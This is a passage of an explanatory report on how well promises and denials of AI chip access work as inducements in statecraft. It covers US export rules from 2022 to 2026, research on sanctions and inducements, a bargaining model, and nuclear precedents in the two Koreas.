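# How well promises of compute access work as inducements in statecraft

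## What does it mean to offer or withhold compute access?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and only a few companies can supply the best ones. A government with power over that supply can use it in foreign policy by withholding chips from a rival, or by offering them to another state as an inducement, on condition that the state changes its behaviour.

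Since October 2022 the United States has both offered and withheld compute access. It has kept its most advanced chips from China and required buyers in many other countries to get permission. It has then bargained over that permission with the Gulf monarchies, in talks about security and their ties to Chinese suppliers, and with China, in talks about trade. In these bargains the United States is the supplier, and the states that want chips are the recipients.

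### The chips and who makes them

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over a vast quantity of data. They then run it to answer queries, a stage known as inference. Both stages need compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe large-scale work that often occupies thousands of chips in a single cluster, and note that general performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute. Their case for governing AI through chips rests on a contrast with the other inputs. People can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, and governments struggle to stop them. A chip is a physical object. Officials can count it, a seller can refuse to ship it, and very few firms can make it. (Sastry and colleagues also point out that some specialised systems perform impressively on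 far less compute, so withholding chips probably does more to slow frontier models than to stop a narrow military application.)

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most buyers want, and its competitor AMD is also American. Neither company manufactures its own chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung are leading suppliers of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The factories depend on a few toolmakers. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan for lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for other processing and for inspection.

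US law can reach a chip sale in which no American takes part, because practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment. It used the rule in 2020 to cut off chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and extended it to advanced computing in October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). An advanced chip therefore stays under American jurisdiction when it goes from Taiwan to a reseller in Singapore, and again when the reseller sells it to a data centre in Malaysia.

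### How a government grants access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. Its basic tool is the export licence, which is permission to ship a controlled item. A seller has to find out whether a sale needs a licence and, if so, how officials will judge the application.

The need for a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into country groups. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise concerns about national security and missile technology, and D:4 includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips need a licence for almost all of these destinations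 and, since November 2026, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a sale to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence since November 2023, wherever the company operates.

The strictest standard for reviewing an application is a presumption of denial, under which officials start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. BIS clarified in October 2023 that it can still approve such an application on its particulars, so the presumption is not a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials start with no presumption either way. A company can also avoid applying for each shipment if BIS has approved it in advance as a "validated end user". BIS created this status in 2007 and opened it to data centres around the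 world in October 2024.

A change in the licence review standard can matter a great deal even when the licence requirement stays the same. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for customers in China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that shipments to China will not delay American orders or exceed half the volume that goes to American customers. It also requires the buyer to screen remote users of the chips.

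All of these duties fall on companies. A licence authorises an exporter's shipments, and no foreign government signs it. When Washington "offers chips" to a state, it is offering to look favourably on firms' licence applications. Anything the state promises in return must go in a separate agreement, if it is written down at all. This separation leaves room for delay. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that Microsoft complained repeatedly about how long it waited for licences to supply its Emirati partner G42, even after G42 had reportedly divested from Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment.

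### Owning chips, renting them, or using what runs on them

"Access" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in what the recipient gets and in what the supplier can take back.

A recipient that owns chips can train whatever it likes on them and rent out the spare capacity. It can also let them reach a party the supplier has barred, which export officials call diversion. Chips can be hosted in one country and owned by a company from another, as when an American cloud company builds a data centre in a Gulf state and keeps title to every chip in it. The host still has some power over the hardware. Winter-Levy describes the worry that a host government could steal model weights from such a data centre or, if officials thought a major breakthrough was close, seize the site.

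Renting gives the user remote access, which means using the chips over a network without possessing them. For training a model, this can be nearly as good as owning the chips, though the provider can end the arrangement. American controls long focused on physical shipments and left remote access largely open, so a Chinese firm could rent chips abroad that it could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November 2026 rule as a way to align the rules for rented capacity with those for shipped chips.

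Access to a finished model gives the recipient the least. The user sends queries and receives answers, but learns little about how to build such a model. Governments also have less to withhold, because developers publish the weights of many capable models for anyone to download. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced unpublished weights, but BIS never enforced it and has since removed the category. A state that wants its own AI industry will usually give up more in return for chips than for access to a model.

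Chips themselves vary enormously, and a promise of "Nvidia chips" means little without the model name. BIS compares them by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Computed from the chips' specifications, the scores are roughly these:

| Nvidia product | Approximate TPP | Place in the range |
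|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | Cut-down chip for the Chinese market |
| H200 | 15,800 | Best of the generation before Blackwell |
| Blackwell (B200) | 36,000 | First data-centre chip of the Blackwell generation |
| Blackwell Ultra (in the GB300) | 60,000 | Later Blackwell chip, sold together with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor |

The January 2026 rule sets a TPP ceiling of 21,000, which admits the H200 and excludes both Blackwell chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip when President Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025. TPP is a crude measure. Nvidia optimised the H20 for inference and for moving data quickly to and from memory, so it is more useful for running models than its TPP suggests.

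### The baseline problem

The value of an offer depends on how the recipient expects to be treated without a deal. That expected treatment is the baseline, and the two sides may disagree about it.

A good example is the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall below the US limits of October 2023 so that it could keep selling in China. The Trump administration halted the sales in April 2025. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia that they could resume. BIS approved the sales in August, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

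Whether the H20 licence was a reward depends on the baseline. It was a reward compared with June 2025, when China could not buy the chip. Compared with March 2025, when China could buy it, the licence ended a punishment but added a surcharge. Compared with September 2022, before the controls existed, it offered Chinese firms a deliberately weakened chip when they had previously been able to buy Nvidia's best.

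The choice of baseline affects what concessions one should expect in return for the licence. A government that sees the licence as restoring access it used to have has little reason to make concessions for it, and some reason to suspect that it will lose access again. The supplier may also be tempted to impose a restriction largely to have something to trade away. An observer who counts the trade as a successful inducement without asking where the restriction came from will overestimate how well inducements work.

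### What counts as success

The success of a bargain over compute depends on whether the recipient changed its behaviour, whether it would have done so anyway, whether the change lasted, and what the supplier gave up.

Removing Huawei equipment from a data centre is a change in behaviour, but signing a memorandum is not yet one. The hardest thing to establish is usually whether the recipient would have acted anyway, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the offer. In May 2025, for example, BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. In July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. China's behaviour did change, but the Congressional Research Service describes its curbs on magnets as a means of pressure and retaliation against American controls. Both sides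 ended up roughly where they had started, and much of what the United States gained may have been the end of a countermeasure.

Duration matters more for chips than for most inducements, since a recipient keeps the hardware after its promise lapses. If the supplier sells, the chips may be diverted to a rival or leave domestic customers short. If it refuses, it loses revenue and goodwill, and the buyer has a reason to look for an outside option, meaning whatever it can get without the supplier: domestic chips, another seller, or rented capacity.

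### Control, diffusion and leverage

Americans disagree about how much those costs matter. Winter-Levy sorts their views into three strategies but warns that the groupings are crude and that people mix them.

Advocates of control would keep the most advanced AI technology within a small group of countries: Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps some other advanced democracies. They would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE. This view appeals to national security officials and to analysts who expect dramatic advances within a few years. Its best-known statement is a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued against letting a Middle Eastern dictatorship control the infrastructure of a new Manhattan Project. Some supporters also argue that more countries at the frontier would mean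 more competitors with a reason to skip safety testing.

Advocates of diffusion favour selling compute widely and quickly. American technology companies and venture capital investors take this view, and so do analysts who think AI will spread slowly through economies, as electricity did. They argue that early sellers lock in customers and that refusing to sell drives buyers to China. They cite American controls on commercial satellites as a warning, because those controls may have helped foreign space industries to grow.

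Much of the disagreement between these two camps is about timing. Even a short delay for rivals is worth many lost sales if decisive breakthroughs are close, but it is worth very little if they are decades away.

A strategy of leverage uses exports to bargain with individual countries, and it is the only one of the three that makes compute an inducement in the full sense. Its supporters differ on what to ask for. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would ask only for AI-related commitments, such as incident reporting, protection of model weights, or a national AI safety institute. More traditional foreign policy practitioners would ask for votes at the United Nations, military basing rights, or distance from Huawei. Winter-Levy's main caution is that a supplier may underrate its chips and trade them for minor concessions, or overrate them and lose the deal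 and perhaps the partner.

In December 2024, Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration was moving towards leverage, and expected Trump to like the deal-making in this approach but care little about safety norms. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined leverage with diffusion by promoting exports of the whole American "AI technology stack" to countries that join an American AI alliance.

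### Main US rule changes, October 2022 to November 2026

The Congressional Research Service lists the changes up to September 2025 in a table, and Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, gives the announcement dates for several of them.

- 7 October 2022: BIS announces the first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, as *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023) records.
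- October 2023: BIS tightens its thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had modified for China, and extends licensing to Chinese-owned firms abroad.
- October 2024: BIS opens validated end-user status to data centres worldwide.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.
- 13 January 2025: The Biden administration announces the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
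- April 2025: The Trump administration requires a licence for sales of the H20 to China.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of proceeds going to the US government.
- 29 August 2025: BIS withdraws validated end-user status from Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China, with effect from the end of the year.
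- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China for a 25% fee, a date and figure that the law firm Pillsbury gives.
- 15 January 2026: BIS adopts case-by-case review for H200-class chips bound for China.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese-owned firms outside China still need licensed sales.
- 19 November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect, with licences for data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese companies and for five more countries.

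## What does research on sanctions and inducements find?

Political scientists have studied how states punish each other much more closely than how they reward each other. They have large collections of sanctions cases but only scattered examples of inducements. Most of the research relevant to a supplier of chips therefore consists of theory, studies of a few famous bargains, and work on threats that also applies to promises with some adjustment. This literature calls the state that makes a threat or an offer the sender, and the state it wants to influence the target.

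### Promises cost more when they work

The basic theory of inducements goes back to Baldwin's *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), which pointed out that a sender has to act on a threat only if the target refuses, but on a promise only if the target agrees. Promises therefore tend to burden the sender more when they succeed, and threats when they fail.

Suppose keeping a promise and carrying out a threat would each cost the sender 10. If the target has an 80% chance of complying either way, the promise has an expected cost of 8 and the threat an expected cost of 2. If the chance is only 20%, the figures swap.

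Baldwin inferred that threats suit demands that a target will probably meet anyway, while promises suit those it will probably resist. Governments can enforce laws with punishments because most people obey them, and punishing the few who don't takes far fewer resources than rewarding everyone who does. States are less likely to comply with each other's demands, so a sender should have more reason to use promises. Baldwin suspected that governments use threats anyway, partly because they overestimate their chances of success. He also noticed that a sender that is unsure of the target can safely make a threat bigger than it needs to be, but will be inclined to make a promise smaller, perhaps so small that the target rejects it.

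Compute doesn't fit this accounting well. Licensing a sale earns American firms money now but risks diversion later, while refusing a licence loses them the sale immediately. A supplier that worries little about diversion will therefore expect to lose little by keeping a promise to sell and much more by carrying out a threat to refuse. The recipient can see this, and may doubt that the supplier would ever refuse.

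Baldwin listed other differences. Promises tend to leave goodwill and need less monitoring, though a recipient can still fake evidence of compliance. They may also invite blackmail, since a sender known for buying off opponents gives others a reason to become opponents. He called all these points tentative hypotheses, drawn from deduction, intuition and research outside politics.

Baldwin also saw that the baseline can move in either direction. A punishment can make a later promise look generous, and once the target expects a reward, the sender can threaten to take it away.

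### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known count of sanctions comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a project that began in 1985. Its third edition (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) uses 174 case studies, but the main dispute concerns the 1990 edition, which covered 115 cases since 1914. For that edition, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott scored each case out of four on how far the sender got what it wanted, and out of four on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called a product of nine or more a success, so a case needed at least a three on both. Forty cases passed, or about one in three.

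The success rate varied with the goal. Sanctions aimed at a modest change of policy succeeded 33% of the time, and those aimed at a major change (other than toppling a government or weakening its army) succeeded 25% of the time. Attempts to destabilise a government succeeded most often, at 52%.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five. A case qualified only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sender threatened or imposed sanctions before the target changed course, and no other explanation was more credible. He judged that force or the threat of force settled 18 of the other 35, including India's four-day conquest of Hyderabad in 1948 and five foreign-sponsored coups. In eight more, the target made no meaningful concession. Six were trade disputes, and the evidence on three was too unclear to judge. If Pape's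 five are the only real successes among the 115 cases, the success rate is about 4%.

I would not use either figure as a base rate.

The higher success rate depends on the researchers' judgement of how much the sanctions contributed. Pape re-examined only the successes, so his recount could lower the rate but not raise it. Some of his verdicts also depend on inferring what a leader was thinking. For example, he attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, citing evidence that Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, feared a general nuclear war. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the dataset with a method better suited to ranked outcomes and found that most of the relationships behind the project's policy advice were not statistically significant.

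Pape separates sanctions, which aim to change a target's political behaviour, from trade wars, which aim at better terms of trade. He also excludes strategic embargoes, which deny a rival critical goods to slow its military progress, regardless of how it behaves. The American chip controls on China began as something close to a strategic embargo. They give Washington leverage only if it is willing to lift them in exchange for concessions, and a government that believes in the embargo will be reluctant to do that.

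He also explains why targets hold out. Nationalism makes people willing to bear considerable hardship before giving in to foreigners. Competent governments find substitutes for lost goods, and rulers shift the pain onto groups that do not support them.

### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Both counts rest mainly on imposed sanctions, which probably biases them. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they start. Most successes should therefore happen at the threat stage, and a list of imposed sanctions leaves them out.

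Suppose senders threaten 100 targets and 40 give in at once. The senders then sanction the other 60, and 12 of those give in later. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 20%, although the senders got their way in 52% of cases.

To deal with this problem, researchers built a dataset called TIES, which records threats as well as sanctions. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its updated version. Analysts have used it to study which threats work. Because earlier studies had contradicted one another, *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, by Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, tested whether results for threats and imposed sanctions held up when the statistical model changed. It found that threats of severe costs are far more effective than threats of mild ones.

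Selection bias should distort the record of inducements in the opposite direction. A promise that works is easy to see because the sender has to deliver something. If the target turns down an offer in private, the sender delivers nothing and may never mention it. Judging chip diplomacy by announced deals therefore leaves out many of the failures.

### Why governments rarely buy concessions

*The trouble with carrots* (Drezner, 1999) lists some famous cases in which inducements succeeded and a larger number in which they failed. The United States helped secure the Camp David accords by promising Egypt and Israel billions of dollars in aid, and in 1990 the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its troops from East Germany in return for DM50 billion. Among the failures, North Vietnam turned down a secret American offer of massive aid if it stopped the war, Russia would not return the Kurile Islands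 for Japanese money, and American trade offers did not change how China treated its dissidents.

Drezner counts an offer as an inducement only if it improves on the status quo, involves a clear exchange, and asks for something well defined. This definition excludes the Marshall Plan, which at first came with no demands, and would also exclude selling chips widely in the hope that buyers will gradually move closer to the United States.

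He attributes the scarcity of inducements to transaction costs, meaning the costs of bargaining over a deal, monitoring it and enforcing it. A sender often sees only a result, which might have causes other than the target's actions. During the Iran-Contra affair, American officials sold arms to Iranians who said they could influence the Lebanese militias holding American hostages. The officials could not observe whether the Iranians had pressed the militias, so the Iranians could claim to have kept their side of the deal however few hostages were released.

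Enforcement is just as hard. Unless both sides deliver at the same moment, one gets what it wants first and must then decide whether to honour the rest of the bargain. Governments, unlike companies, cannot go to court if the other side breaks its promise.

Drezner expects inducements to be more common and more successful between democracies, because their leaders suffer politically for breaking their word and their press and opposition make cheating harder to hide. International organisations also help, because a vote is a concession that everyone can see. In 1961 the United States agreed to pay for $5 million of airport facilities in Haiti, and got Haiti's vote to expel Cuba from the Organization of American States.

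The other half of Drezner's theory concerns expected conflict. He had already argued, in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), that senders and targets both consider future disputes. A sender that expects many disputes is quick to threaten, but its target is slow to concede, since any concession could weaken it in the next one. The sender is also unwilling to offer an adversary inducements, because they might strengthen it. Drezner therefore predicts that senders will pressure adversaries first and offer inducements only when pressure fails. With allies, a sender that already provides benefits can simply threaten to withdraw them. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* develops this last idea for foreign aid, on the theory that existing aid relationships give a sender more leverage when it threatens sanctions.

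Drezner calls his evidence a plausibility probe. It consists of a statistical analysis of American decisions between 1950 and 1992 and a comparison of two Korean cases. His theory also needs some adjustment for chips. He reasons that adversaries will be the most eager to accept a reward because it makes them stronger. That is true of cash, but chips need replacing every few years and come with software and support from the seller, so they may leave the adversary more dependent. A government that expects frequent disputes with the seller has good reason to refuse them.

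A sender can also try to close off the target's alternatives by recruiting other suppliers. But according to Drezner, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, repeated statistical tests have found either no link or a negative one between cooperation among senders and the success of sanctions. One possible reason is that senders seek partners mainly in the hard cases.

### The assurance problem

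A threat leaves the target with a real choice only if complying will spare it the punishment. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1966 with the example of a gunman who warns a man not to take another step, which implies that he will not shoot if the man stops. Most later research focused on making threats believable and took this implied assurance for granted.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that power makes a sender's threats more credible but its assurances less credible. A stronger sender can carry out its threats more easily, but it can also more easily make new demands after the target has complied. They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who imagined advising the US government in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers.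 Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Respondents also read either that China had kept a territorial agreement with Vietnam for five years or that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to move against American forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. Chinese superiority made the threat more credible by about 0.45 points and the assurance less credible by about 0.21, so it helped China on balance. A record of restraint made the assurance more credible by about 0.35 points and respondents about 13% less willing to resist, with no detectable effect on the threat's credibility.

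According to the paper, this balance could reverse for a sender whose threats people already believe, since extra power would add little to the threat but still damage the assurance. The experiment is a limited guide to how governments behave, because its participants were ordinary citizens responding to an imaginary military crisis as advisers to a superpower. A small state negotiating for chips has much less room to stand firm.

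Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this conflict the assurance dilemma and illustrates it with the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of his book on the subject, explains how a target that complies can still be punished even when the sender is sincere. The sender may have tied several demands to one punishment, so that meeting one of them brings no relief. An ally or a legislature with demands of its own may punish the target anyway. The target's concession may also reveal something that leads the sender to ask for more. To prevent these problems, Pauly suggests that the sender attach a separate punishment to each demand, win over or exclude possible spoilers, and show the target how much it already knows. In the nuclear weapons cases he studied, targets were more likely to concede after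 they had become more confident in the sender's assurances than after its threats alone had become more frightening.

In one of his examples, the targets were computer users rather than states. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. Victims had little reason to think they would get their files back if they paid, and a week later only about 300 had paid.

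Chips raise the same difficulty. A recipient has to believe that the supplier will deliver what it promised and keep delivering it. It also has to believe that the supplier will not hold up later shipments over an unrelated dispute, which is Pauly's problem of entangled demands.

In the model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only when the two sides would otherwise go to war. Something similar should hold for inducements. A recipient may accept an offer from a supplier it hardly trusts if the offer is valuable enough and complying is easy enough.

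### When should a recipient accept?

A small model shows how much trust a recipient needs. Let V be the value of the promised access, p the chance that the supplier keeps its promise, C the cost of complying, and A the value of the outside option, which the recipient gives up by accepting. The recipient should accept if

pV − C > A

The recipient incurs C whether or not the supplier delivers, so p multiplies only V. The offer is therefore acceptable only if the recipient's trust in the supplier, p, exceeds (A + C)/V.

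If V = 10, C = 4 and A = 1, the recipient should accept when p is above 0.5. If another seller appears or domestic chips improve, and A rises to 4, p must exceed 0.8 for the same offer to be worth accepting. If A reaches 6, even a promise that is certain to be kept gives the recipient no reason to accept.

The supplier could respond by offering more. With A = 4 and p = 0.5, it would have to raise V from 10 to more than 16. Baldwin's asymmetry applies because the bigger promise costs more to keep. The supplier would also be more tempted to break it, so p may fall as V rises.

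Whether the recipient can undo its concession matters a great deal. Suppose that it can recover the whole of C if the supplier breaks its word. It then compares p(V − C) with A, and the thresholds fall:

| | A = 1 | A = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient cannot recover the cost of complying | p > 0.5 | p > 0.8 |
| Recipient can recover all of it | p > 0.17 | p > 0.67 |

A recipient that doubts the supplier's promise should prefer reversible concessions, such as pausing purchases from a rival seller, to irreversible ones, such as tearing out equipment it has already paid for. Dividing the bargain into stages has a similar effect, because each side then risks only one stage at a time.

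A supplier keeps more leverage if its side of the deal is reversible, as when it delivers chips gradually or rents out access. A recipient that already holds its chips will keep complying only if it values future supply more than what it gives up by complying. But the supplier's power to cut off access at will also makes the recipient doubt that access will last, so more supplier control usually means a lower p.

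### What to expect from bargains over compute

The model implies that a supplier's record of keeping promises should affect the concessions it can get. Recipients that have seen it reverse its rules or add conditions after a deal should ask for early delivery and offer concessions that are small or easy to undo. Power will not make up for a poor record, because a near-monopoly on the best chips lowers A, which helps the supplier, but also makes it easier for the supplier to return with new demands.

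The supplier's leverage should be strongest before delivery and weaken as chips arrive, unless the recipient needs a steady flow of new ones. Concessions that the supplier can verify should be easier to obtain than those it must take on trust. For example, a supplier can check whether a company has removed a rival's hardware, but will struggle to check whether a government is supervising its AI developers carefully.

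How well inducements work should depend on the target's alternatives and on how much conflict the two sides expect. Inducements should work best with friendly states that have few alternatives, and worst with rivals that are building their own industry. Drezner's argument about democracies complicates this, because a wealthy autocracy may want chips badly and still be hard to hold to a bargain. With an adversary, the supplier would probably offer access after pressure has failed, and offer less than its best.

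### What the model leaves out

Unlike the recipient in the model, a government is not a single buyer with a price. Baldwin observed that statesmen think it honourable to fight and dishonourable to buy their way out of a fight. When North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, it was unthinkable that President Johnson would offer to buy it back. Concern for status can also lead a recipient to refuse an offer if it looks like a bribe or the goods look second-rate.

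Domestic politics can block a deal that would benefit the country as a whole. A ministry that wants a data centre and a company that would lose its Chinese supplier judge the deal differently, and those who would lose from it may be strong enough to stop it. On the sender's side, a legislature or a new president may refuse to honour the deal. The model represents all of this with p, although a recipient may fully trust the officials it negotiates with and still doubt their successors.

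The most serious omission is the sender's temptation to ask for more. Pauly sees this in the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. When the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions on 28 August, President Roosevelt replied within a week by adding two conditions, and on 26 November the Americans presented ten further demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did. (Pauly grants that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war begun by a fanatical and militaristic government.)

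The numbers above show why the temptation is so strong. Before the deal, a recipient with V = 10 and A = 1 will give up as much as 9 in total to a supplier it trusts completely. Suppose it gives up 4 and lets its outside option lapse. It can't recover the 4, and refusing a new demand would leave it with nothing, so it would give up almost 10 more to get the chips. A recipient that sees this coming has good reason to keep its outside option open even after accepting the offer.

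## Did offers of nuclear technology buy lasting commitments?

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for governments trading access to a strategic technology for restraint. Since the 1950s the United States has offered reactors, fuel and training to states that promise not to build nuclear weapons. Some of those promises are decades old, so historians know what happened to them when the supplier changed its mind, the recipient felt less safe or another seller appeared.

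Most of the disputes concern two technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or into a bomb. A state that masters either technology is much closer to a weapon, so suppliers have tried to sell reactors while keeping buyers from acquiring either one.

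### Atoms for Peace and Article IV

Eisenhower (1953) proposed the original version of the bargain in *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993) summarises his proposal as one in which the nuclear powers would give weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new international agency, which would share them with other countries for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but its main role became inspection. The United States supplied technology through agreements with individual countries, and required security standards and inspections in return. Lovering (2026), in *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"*, calls this an "elementary bargain" and judges that it worked, since the United States exported more than 60 commercial reactors to 17 countries. Those exports show that the offer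 was attractive, but not whether it restrained the buyers.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended the bargain to most of the world. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers also promise to pursue disarmament.

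Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Many states think it protects both, while the United States has tried to limit their spread even among its friends. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers to stop selling these technologies to states that lacked them, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017) he could not get a consensus. The Obama administration instead sought renunciations from individual countries in exchange for American cooperation, each of which was a new bargain on top of the treaty.

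### South Korea's reprocessing plant

South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, partly because Canada had made this a condition of selling it a reactor. By then President Park Chung-hee had authorised secret work on a bomb. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, traces his motives to doubts about American protection, which grew after the Nixon administration decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops in South Korea.

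Park's government had arranged to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from France. South Korean officials called it a training facility, too small to matter. American officials calculated that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The treaty did not forbid the plant, so Washington had to persuade Seoul to give up something it could legally own.

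In late summer 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korea to cancel the contract. He offered American support for a multinational plant in the region and further nuclear cooperation. He also warned that Congress would reject a loan for Kori-2, the country's second American-built power reactor. South Korea had been expecting that loan, so his proposal was mainly a threat to withdraw a benefit, with a modest promise attached.

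South Korea refused in September and again in October. Its officials kept asking why Japan could buy a much larger French plant. Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

In *Korean Reprocessing*, a secret November memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Habib and Lord (1975) wrote that $249 million in credits was at stake. They suspected that Seoul was partly bluffing and thought Seoul believed Washington was bluffing too. They worried most that the United States would lose leverage as South Korea gained access to more nuclear suppliers, and French firms were already discussing reactor sales. They proposed pressing Seoul harder without threatening the security relationship or cutting off fuel already under contract.

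Cooperation from other suppliers left South Korea with much weaker alternatives to a deal with the United States. France had said that it would accept cancellation if its contractor, Saint-Gobain, recovered its costs, which Lodal and Elliott's *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* put at roughly $4 million. Canada told Seoul that it could not sell its reactors without an assurance that the plant would not go ahead. In December, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), South Korea asked for "concrete information" about the help it would get if it cancelled. The United States replied that it would send personnel to discuss cooperation once Seoul had decided. This was the assurance problem again, because Seoul had to decide before those discussions could begin. It ended the French talks in January 1976. Kissinger later agreed with the Canadian foreign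 minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

The weapons programme lasted until December. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, attribute Park's decision to suspend it mainly to demonstrations of American military commitment, including a huge show of force after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in August 1976. They also cite an American threat to cut off support for the nuclear power programme, and warnings to top officials that the bomb project endangered the alliance. According to the CIA, the weapons team had also performed poorly and South Korea had no immediate need for a bomb. Reactors were clearly part of the bargain, but they seem unlikely to have been enough without the alliance.

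Lodal and Elliott had warned that a cancellation might not last, because Seoul's reasons for wanting a weapon would remain. They were partly right, as missile work resumed in September 1977 and some researchers tried to keep the nuclear option open. But in June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of current weapons design, enrichment or reprocessing. Half a century later, South Korea still has no reprocessing plant, though it has never stopped wanting more freedom. In the talks that led to its 2015 agreement, it sought advance American consent to enrich and reprocess but did not get it, according to *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* (Kim, 2026).

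### North Korea's plutonium freeze

The 1994 Agreed Framework was a much more explicit exchange, this time with an adversary. North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium, and the plant that reprocessed their fuel. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. In return, the United States agreed to organise a consortium, which became the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build two light-water reactors that would be harder to use for weapons.

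According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the reactors were to supply 2,000 megawatts by 2003. In the meantime, North Korea would receive 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year from 1996. The agreement postponed the hardest steps for at least five years. These included dismantling the old facilities, inspecting suspected waste sites and removing used fuel rods from the country.

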